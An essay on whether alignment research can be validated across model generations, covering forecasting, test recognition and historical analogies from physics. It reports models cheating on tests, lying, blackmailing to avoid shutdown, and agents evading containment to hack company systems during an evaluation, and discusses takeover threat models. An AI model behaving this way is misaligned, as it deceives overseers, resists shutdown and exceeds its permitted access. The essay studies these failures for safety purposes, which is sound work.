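Some alignment research is much easier to check than the overall safety of a powerful system. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves | Training a model to flatter users less |
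| Normal science | They compare its claims with experiments and make new predictions | Studying how a model's internal workings produce its answers |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety assessment has left out an important danger |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, helped by experiments and mathematics. Their record in philosophy and in predicting the distant future is much worse, and disagreements there can last for generations. As models improve, some questions that once depended on theory can be studied by experiment. Deceptive AI systems were once mainly a subject for theorists, but researchers can now run experiments on some forms of deception.

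People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because capable professors wrote it and had no reason to mislead anyone. Similarly, developers can study how an AI that does research behaves on work they can check, and look for signs of deception inside the model. This becomes more important as its research gets harder to understand. But developers still have to predict its behavior on work they can't check from its behavior on work they can, and that prediction may not be valid.

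Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experiments will be enough to build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as the best human experts. These AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that someone still has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement of risk. They differ more over how far people can trust that judgement and how much new conceptual work is needed to make it.

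### Predictive validity across a gap in capability

Most of these arguments concern predictive validity, here the correlation between alignment methods' scores on current models and their effects on a decisive system.

A simple model shows why the size of the gap matters. Suppose the scores on each generation of models correlate at 0.9 with the scores on the next, and depend on earlier generations only through the one just before. The correlation across n generations is then:

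correlation after n generations = 0.9ⁿ

If test results on one generation of models have a correlation of 0.9 with results on the next, the correlation falls to 0.59 after five generations and 0.35 after ten. Results from today's models would therefore be a poor guide to a system ten generations away. But developers who repeated the tests on every generation would only have to predict one generation ahead.

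In general, the overall correlation is the product of the correlations at each step, so it is zero if any step's correlation is zero. Optimists expect every step to be small enough for the tests to remain useful. Pessimists expect the tests to fail at one or more steps, and fear that this will include the step where failure becomes irreversible.

Developers need to predict both which method will work best on a later model and how well it will work. A high correlation between results on current and later models isn't enough for the second. Suppose one method removes 90 per cent of a model's bad behaviour and another removes 80 per cent, but on the next model they remove 30 and 20 per cent. The ranking holds, but neither method may be good enough.

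Small chances of error can also add up over a series of deployments. If each safety assessment has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. How worrying this is depends on how many of the mistakes would be irreversible.

### The case for learning one generation at a time

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but rejects the claim that researchers can't learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. For example, they can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures and try to meet currently unmet standards for understanding models.

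He also doubts that AI will go from safe to dangerous in a single leap. Developers keep training models as their abilities gradually increase, so they don't have to align a weak system and hope that the result carries over to a vastly stronger one. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with a new technology, other systems will do slightly less impressive things, including useful alignment research. Training would tend to select systems that use their abilities over systems that hide them.

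Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance as well. Solving it would let them study the problems it might have hidden, while failing to solve it would already be fatal, so later problems would hardly matter. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about faults that appear late, but only if researchers know that they have solved deception.

Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of experiments for some of the most important questions. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

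Experience since then has given the optimists some support. According to Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), some researchers had predicted that greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, would produce deceptive agents with aims of their own. When companies did expand it, several early models behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these early models were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown.

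Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was worried enough in 2025 to write an internal memo about it, but he now says the memo aged badly. Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025 in automated audits like those Chen and colleagues used. Fairly simple changes to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

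Developers noticed, survived and largely corrected these real failures within a few months, as Christiano's argument would predict. But Anthropic used the audits both to guide training and to measure its success, so some of the improvement may appear only in the audits. Leike calls the audits the best available measure of alignment, but very imperfect. He says their results agree with other tests and with users' impressions. That agreement is a useful check, but a much less demanding one than comparing the results with a large sample of behaviour in real use.

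Leike also says that alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Under his plan, developers would first build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust, while they can still follow its work. That AI would then help align more capable systems, so people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence directly. He admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear answers, and that alignment research is such a task.

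### Models that recognise tests

A test can lose its validity if a model recognises it and behaves differently. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then:

measured rate of bad behaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate will halve to 1 per cent, even though its behaviour in real use is no better. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, so this error could grow as the results become more important.

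Leike reports early signs of this problem in Anthropic's models. The company estimated the effect of test recognition by examining the models' internal workings. It also found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. The final model recognised tests less often and behaved better in testing, which is the opposite of what you'd expect if recognition had been causing most of the good behaviour. Leike's best guess is that recognition explains only a small part of the overall improvement, but he can't say whether this is true of other companies' models.

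Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents reasoned at length about how an evaluation would score them, and this encouraged them to keep breaking rules. They had read about the scoring online and thought they needed more evidence to pass, but OpenAI's version of the test worked differently. A model's mistaken beliefs about a test can therefore affect the result as much as correct ones.

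### The July 2026 incident

Those agents were taking an internal test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet and one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of this began as an attempt to cheat on the test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

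Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI had seen some of the same behaviour before. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common and sometimes earned rewards.

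The earlier observations evidently contained useful information, but the people who could have stopped the evaluation didn't know about them or understand what they meant, so the failure was partly institutional. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, the company had improved its monitors using what it learnt from the incident, so running the May version on data from July would be a better test of prediction.

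The incident also shows how much behaviour can depend on test conditions. OpenAI ran this evaluation without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation more than a hundredfold. Good behaviour in ChatGPT would therefore have been a poor guide to the laboratory result, which would in turn have greatly overstated the risk in ChatGPT.

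Leike had reported in January that GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 in alignment audits. The July incident, which involved later OpenAI models, shows that a good score for one generation didn't rule out serious misbehaviour by another about six months later. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2's score was wrong. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

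Both sides of the dispute can reasonably cite the incident. OpenAI survived it, identified several causes and began changing its training, as Christiano's argument suggests a company could. But the test itself caused the harm, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. As models become more capable, testing them may become more dangerous.

### Where the resemblance could break

A series of survivable failures is reassuring only if later systems resemble earlier ones. The clearest reason to expect otherwise is that a misaligned system might behave just like an aligned one until it had a realistic chance of seizing control. Yudkowsky suggests that some problems may not appear until a system has that chance.

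A break could also come when people can no longer understand a system's work. Many current methods, including Leike's audits, depend on people or weaker models recognising bad behaviour. OpenAI was able to reconstruct much of the July incident because the agents had written out their reasoning. A future system might not leave such a readable record.

Several pieces of evidence could also fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to manipulate its own training. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

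Gradual progress doesn't rule out a late jump in capability. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a future in which models improve predictably until they can do research on their own, then quickly become superintelligent unless someone intervenes. Plans such as Leike's work only if developers can pause at roughly human level long enough to use the AI researchers they have built.

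These arguments show how a break could happen, but not that it will. A system might well make clumsy attempts to gain control before it could succeed, and developers could learn from those. Some of the agents in July refused to join the attack, and others objected to particular tactics. Researchers can partly test whether future warning signs will be as visible by studying how models change from one generation to the next.

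### Scoring forecasts between generations

Developers could estimate validity by using results from existing models to predict how each new model will behave, then checking the predictions. They would forecast, for example, how often the new model will deceive users, whether a training method will still work, and whether agents will try to escape from a test environment. They would record these forecasts before anyone tests the model, and later compare them with its test results and its behaviour in real use.

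For yes-or-no questions, the error of a forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to an event that happened would have an error of 0.81, while someone who gave it 60 per cent would have an error of 0.16. Researchers could compare the average error with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the new model will behave like the last one:

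skill = 1 − (average error of the forecasts / average error of the simple rule)

If the forecasts have an average error of 0.12 and the simple rule's is 0.20, the skill is 0.4. A skill of zero or less would mean that the researchers' understanding of alignment hadn't helped them predict any better than the simple rule.

Such a record would also make past disagreements easier to judge, because written probabilities would show who had been right and by how much. Christiano believes that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous decade, he would have lost many of them to people like Christiano. Leike's memo turned out to be too pessimistic, but it expressed a general worry, which nobody can score.

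Forecasts should cover different gaps in capability. If researchers can predict the next generation well but do no better than chance three generations ahead, they should be very cautious about claims about decisive systems. To avoid waiting years for results, they could give forecasters only the evidence available in 2023 and ask them to predict the behaviour of models from 2026. The forecaster could be an AI model trained only on older data, since people who already know what happened would have an unfair advantage. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI research agents in a similar way, using completed studies published after the agents' training data ends.

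Some of the tests should stay secret from the people training the models. Otherwise a forecast that deception will fall might come true only because developers trained the next model to pass that test. Forecasts of whether a method will still work on more capable models would be especially useful. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on somewhat larger models, but the one method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear effect. Many such attempts, with predictions recorded beforehand, would show how often methods carry over and which kinds are most reliable.

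The main limitation is the small number of model generations. Even if forecasters saw no serious surprise in ten generations, the chance of one in each generation could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hundred generations without a surprise would lower that upper limit to 3 per cent, but developers are unlikely to have that many before they build a decisive system. Asking more questions about each model helps less than it seems, because forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together.

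The calculation also assumes that the next generation is no more likely to bring a surprise than earlier ones were, which Yudkowsky disputes. A good forecasting record would therefore be stronger evidence about the next ordinary model than about the first one able to take control. A bad record would be easier to interpret, because researchers who couldn't predict how models would change even over small steps would have little reason to trust their predictions over a large one.

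## Can abler researchers make up for missing feedback?

Alignment lacks direct tests on decisive systems, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about how much researcher ability matters. Some think greater ability would help little, because nobody could tell a brilliant proposal from a merely persuasive one. Others think ability matters more in alignment than in almost any other field, because researchers must work out by reasoning what they can't learn from tests.

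Much of the disagreement is about judgement, the ability to recognise good ideas without a test. Such judgement would be extremely valuable, and producing more good ideas achieves little if nobody can recognise them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one alignment proposal in a hundred would work, and that a researcher believes in 90 per cent of the proposals that would work and 10 per cent of those that wouldn't. A proposal she believes in then has only about an 8 per cent chance of working. Doubling the share of good proposals would raise that chance to about 16 per cent. If she instead believed in only one bad proposal in a thousand, it would rise to 90 per cent.

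### The case for raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think enhanced people might reach that standard. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that today's researchers' belief that they have solved alignment is weak evidence that they have. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't.

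Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, makes a related case for human intelligence amplification, which he works on. He expects extra intelligence to help AI safety more than it helps people building powerful AI regardless of the consequences, because those people can learn from repeated failures, while anyone trying to build it safely may get only one attempt. He also thinks the field is short of ideas, since nobody knows how to align a superintelligence or how to stop others from building one. But people would be just as ignorant if they had a good idea and couldn't confirm it, so this doesn't show whether the field is limited by researcher ability or by validation.

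Yudkowsky's guesses suggest that missing feedback is the deeper problem. He thinks ordinary researchers could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that, after a hundred years, unenhanced researchers would choose a plausible non-solution that kills everyone. The main difference between the two cases is the retries, so on this view researchers need to be more intelligent because they can't retry.

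The alchemists are a less helpful example than they seem. Isaac Newton was one of the ablest people in history, and he spent decades on alchemy and got nowhere. He succeeded in mechanics, where he had mathematics and centuries of astronomical observations to work with. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that even Newton wasn't clever enough for alchemy, but there is no direct evidence that a cleverer person would have done better, because nobody has met one.

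Enhancement would also take a long time. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post about projects to fund, favours genetic methods but concedes that they would benefit only future children and be hard to improve by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies. Under their plan, governments would first have to shut down frontier AI development, and many enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to work.

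Some people worry that if there were more very able people, more people would build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this could happen, but thinks very able people would also see the danger sooner, and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss. But many able people already work at AI companies, and they disagree about how dangerous their work is.

### Why more researchers might not help

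Soares has also argued that each leading alignment researcher follows a separate line of thought, which colleagues can speed up only a little. Recruiting more such researchers therefore starts more lines of thought but doesn't bring any of them much closer to completion.

Critics reply that separate searches still help, because only one has to succeed. Suppose each researcher searches separately and would take 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of ten. If the times follow a normal distribution, the fastest of ten researchers would finish in about 35 years and the fastest of a hundred in about 25. Making a single researcher twice as fast would also cut the time to 25 years, so it would help as much as adding 99 researchers.

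But the example assumes that everyone would recognise the solution. If some lines of thought lead to convincing mistakes, a hundred researchers will also reach the first such mistake sooner than one would.

Poor tests could themselves explain why researchers' efforts don't accumulate. A chemist can use a stranger's result without sharing the stranger's outlook, because a third laboratory can repeat the experiment. Alignment theorists who can't settle which of them is right have less reason to build on one another's work. Better validation might therefore make extra researchers more useful, even if their ability stayed the same.

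### Delegating work that you can't judge

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the customer's ignorance would be the main obstacle to doing so. He starts from a comedy sketch in which a customer asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A customer who understands so little can't ask for the right thing, choose the right expert or notice a bad result. If she doesn't notice a mistake, she can't correct it by trying again.

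In a comment on the post, Jonathan Paulson objected that people regularly delegate work they couldn't do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. Wentworth replied that this mostly works when the product is fairly standard and other experts can spot bad work. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, pointed out that a customer without expertise can buy something very difficult if success is obvious. President Kennedy didn't have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV of France couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody in his time had a standard method for testing treatments. The two largely agreed that alignment currently has no such check.

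A later review of Wentworth's post defends the general principle that checking is easier than inventing. If this principle were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone who hadn't. The reviewer thinks cautious developers could get some value from delegation if they moved slowly and had strong protection against deception, though they don't yet know how to build that protection.

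Wentworth recommends that people learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial understanding to help. This is an argument for expertise, which people can acquire with study, and only indirectly for higher intelligence. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) also stresses researchers' experience and good judgement, which he thinks AI will make more valuable. He says the main bottleneck is choosing directions and turning vague worries into precise questions, and he doesn't expect AI to replace human judgement in this work within 18 months.

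### The case for changing institutions instead

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in automated alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the common assumption that this research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, which leads some forecasters to expect most of the work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper is about the intelligence of AI systems, but enhanced people would face many of the same barriers. At OpenAI in 2026, for instance, a cleverer engineer who noticed agents breaking rules would still have needed a way to get the evaluation stopped.

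*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that alignment researchers concentrate on the worst case, share their materials from the start and have several teams try to break each claim. Mainstream AI research, by contrast, rewards good average scores and gives people little reason to publish failures or attack one another's results. A company could adopt the proposed rules within months, while a child born after genetic enhancement would need two decades or more to become a researcher. The rules would help most where a rival team can run a decisive check. In a purely conceptual dispute, several teams might offer different opinions without settling the question.

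Companies also have a commercial reason to get better at evaluating research. Carlsmith notes that the same difficulty slows the automation of other sciences and of AI capabilities research, so he expects companies to work hard on it. He worries that the improvements could come too late for alignment, or that mistakes in other fields may matter much less than mistakes in alignment.

### Is feedback overrated in early science?

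Some alignment researchers think their field already pays too much attention to feedback. An engineer knows what she is trying to build and can measure how close she is, but people starting a new science may not know which questions to ask. When Charles Darwin joined the *Beagle* in 1831, he assumed, like most naturalists, that species were permanent. He could not have used a score to measure his progress toward the idea of evolution. People who insist on quick feedback may drop such questions, or replace them with neater ones that don't address the original problem.

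Others share the worry about easy questions, but they think researchers drift towards topics with ready-made benchmarks because nobody has invented good feedback for the harder ones. Michael Faraday, who did much of the early work on electricity and magnetism, got constant feedback from his experiments and still discovered things nobody was looking for.

Darwin also needed feedback after he had his idea. He soaked seeds in salt water to see whether plants could have reached remote islands by sea, and he bred pigeons to study how much a species could vary. Noticing the right question depended heavily on his ability, but he needed more than twenty years of evidence to persuade other biologists.

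### How Einstein got general relativity right

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show that a person can find the truth from very little evidence. He started in 1907 with the idea that someone falling freely wouldn't feel their own weight, and published the final equations of general relativity in November 1915. He had no satellite data showing that clocks run at different rates at different heights, and hardly any observations that contradicted Newton's theory of gravity.

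But Einstein had several ways to check his theory. Any new theory of gravity had to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's worked, and also with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. Careful experiments had shown that objects made of different materials fall in the same way. Astronomers had also measured Mercury's orbit well enough to know that it turned by 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's theory could explain.

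Einstein needed those checks, because he made serious mistakes. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending during a 1914 eclipse, but the First World War broke out before it could. A successful measurement would have contradicted him. In 1913 he published a version of his theory that accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and he went on defending it for about two years. The final version gave 43. In 1919 British astronomers measured the bending of starlight and found roughly what the final theory predicted.

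Gunnar Nordström, one of the other physicists working on gravity, had a consistent theory that Einstein took seriously, but it predicted that the Sun wouldn't bend starlight. Historians remember Einstein because he turned out to be right, so we can't tell from his success how often such reasoning works. Einstein later spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. His ability may have declined with age, but he also had much less evidence to guide him.

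### Bombs that needed a test and one that didn't

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had to decide how far they could trust their calculations. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 worked by firing one piece of uranium into another. Nobody had ever exploded a bomb of this design. The United States had barely enough enriched uranium for a single bomb, so a full test would have used up the supply.

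The designers had measured nearly everything they needed to know. They had fired the gun with ordinary uranium, which can't explode, and found out how much enriched uranium would sustain a chain reaction. In one experiment they dropped a slug of enriched material through a hole in a larger assembly, which started a reaction that lasted a fraction of a second. They also had a wide margin for error, because the bomb would serve its purpose even if the explosion was much smaller than they expected.

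They had planned a similar gun for plutonium. Early samples, made in tiny amounts in a particle accelerator, seemed suitable. But in 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor released many more stray neutrons, which would have set the bomb off too early and wasted most of its power. The early samples had been a poor proxy for the plutonium that the bomb would contain.

The alternative was to surround a ball of plutonium with explosives and crush it evenly from all sides. The designers could test the explosives and use harmless metals in place of plutonium, but they couldn't be confident that everything would work together. So they exploded a complete device in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945. Before the test, some of the world's best physicists bet on the size of the explosion. Their guesses ranged from zero to 45 kilotons, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, guessed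 0.3. The true figure was between 20 and 25. Isidor Rabi won with 18, a number he reportedly chose because he arrived late and few others were left.

Before Trinity, the physicists had also considered a danger they could never test safely. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others correctly calculated that the burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, even under assumptions that made ignition more likely. This is probably the most encouraging example for anyone who hopes to reason safely about a first critical try.

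Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, is the most discouraging example. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuelled further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. The designers were very able and had tested a hydrogen device before, but that device used a different fuel.

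### When reasoning was reliable

| Case | Trusted theory | Parts tested beforehand | Size of possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Yes, for the cases Newton's theory already explained | Mercury's orbit and falling objects | Known for the measurements |
| Uranium bomb | Yes | Nearly all | Known well enough, with a wide margin |
| Plutonium bomb | Yes, but hard to apply to the implosion | Many, but not all together | Too large to skip a full test |
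| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Some of the nuclear reactions | Unlikely assumptions still gave a safe answer |
| Castle Bravo | Yes, but it left out a reaction | Many, but not with this fuel | Badly underestimated |
| Aligning a decisive system | No | Some faults in current models | Unknown |

Ability alone doesn't explain why some projects in the table succeeded and others failed, because exceptional people worked on all of them. Reasoning worked best when researchers could rely on a theory that had passed many earlier tests, measure the parts separately and estimate how wrong they might be. Castle Bravo shows that an estimate can still be badly wrong if it leaves out something nobody has thought of.

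Alignment researchers know exactly how training adjusts a model's parameters, but they have no trusted theory that predicts which aims the model will end up with. They can measure some faults separately. Chen and colleagues measured ten, but didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a future model would probably undergo. A decisive system may also differ from current models, as reactor plutonium differed from the first samples.

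Researchers also don't know how large their errors could be. The physicists who worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere could assume the worst about each reaction and still get a safe answer. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the chance that a model is hiding its aims.

AI companies don't seem to expect reasoning alone to make up for missing feedback. A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that Anthropic has said it must build frontier systems to do safety research on them. But a company that sells such systems has other reasons to build them, so Anthropic's statement is weak evidence about what theorists could achieve.

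### What mathematical proof could supply

A mathematical proof is a kind of validation that doesn't require running the system. For example, researchers have proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification in every possible case. A simple program can check each step of such a proof, so people could rely on the result even if they didn't trust the proof's author, human or AI. Such proofs would largely solve Wentworth's delegation problem for any question people could state precisely.

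Proofs depend on their assumptions, though. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can change data in the rows next to it, and attackers have used this to take control of computers. A proof about the software alone wouldn't rule that out. The Castle Bravo calculation had the same weakness, because it may have been correct for every reaction it included but it left out one that mattered.

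Alignment researchers might prove that a piece of software blocks all network traffic except approved messages. Such a proof could have helped against the agents that got around OpenAI's controls in July 2026, if it had covered the route they took. But it wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to approve a harmful message. Proving that a model won't manipulate anyone would require an exact definition of manipulation that also covers cases nobody has imagined. The difficulty of writing that definition is an example of Africa's bottleneck. AI may make proofs much easier to produce, but somebody still has to judge whether a theorem captures what people care about. Abler researchers might judge this better, and others could at least partly test the definition by looking for cases where it fails.

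### What would favour each side

Researchers could study now, without waiting for enhanced humans, whether ability improves judgement in alignment. They would first need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on reputation within the field, such as performance on unfamiliar problems in mathematics and science.

| Observation | If ability can replace feedback | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers separately rate the same untested proposals | Abler ones agree more | Abler ones disagree as much as others |
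| They forecast how new models will behave | Abler ones score better, even several generations ahead | Their advantage disappears as the gap grows |
| They look for hidden flaws in proposals, without running experiments | Abler ones find many more | Almost everyone misses the same flaws |
| They define a property that a proof should guarantee | Critics find few gaps in abler researchers' definitions | Critics find gaps in nearly all of them |

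The level of agreement among researchers limits how valid their judgement can be, just as the consistency of a laboratory test's results limits the test's validity. If leading researchers' ratings correlated at only 0.1 and their errors were unrelated, the validity of their judgement would be about 0.32. High agreement would be less informative, because people who trained together may share the same mistakes. Yudkowsky and Christiano have thought about alignment for many years and still disagree about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. At least one of them must be badly wrong about something important, although someone cleverer than both might be able to tell which.

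Forecasts are a better test because they can eventually be checked against what happens. They would also show whether able people had learnt from good feedback or merely become more confident, as Kahneman and Klein would expect where feedback is poor. If ability and accuracy correlated at 0.3, a study would need about 85 researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. That is feasible in a field of several hundred people, but the correlation could be weaker among people who are all fairly able.

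The hidden-flaw experiment would be quicker. Organisers could take alignment methods that failed for reasons that only became clear in later experiments, remove the results and ask researchers to predict what went wrong. They would have to use unpublished work, or participants might remember the answers. They should also include methods that succeeded, because someone who predicts failure every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

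If abler researchers did much better on all these tasks, the case for enhancement would be stronger, though it would still require extrapolating beyond the range of ability anyone has observed. If they did no better, supporters of enhancement would have to argue that judgement improves only above a level nobody has reached. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to arguing this when they describe people a step or two beyond Einstein, and no study of existing researchers could rule it out.
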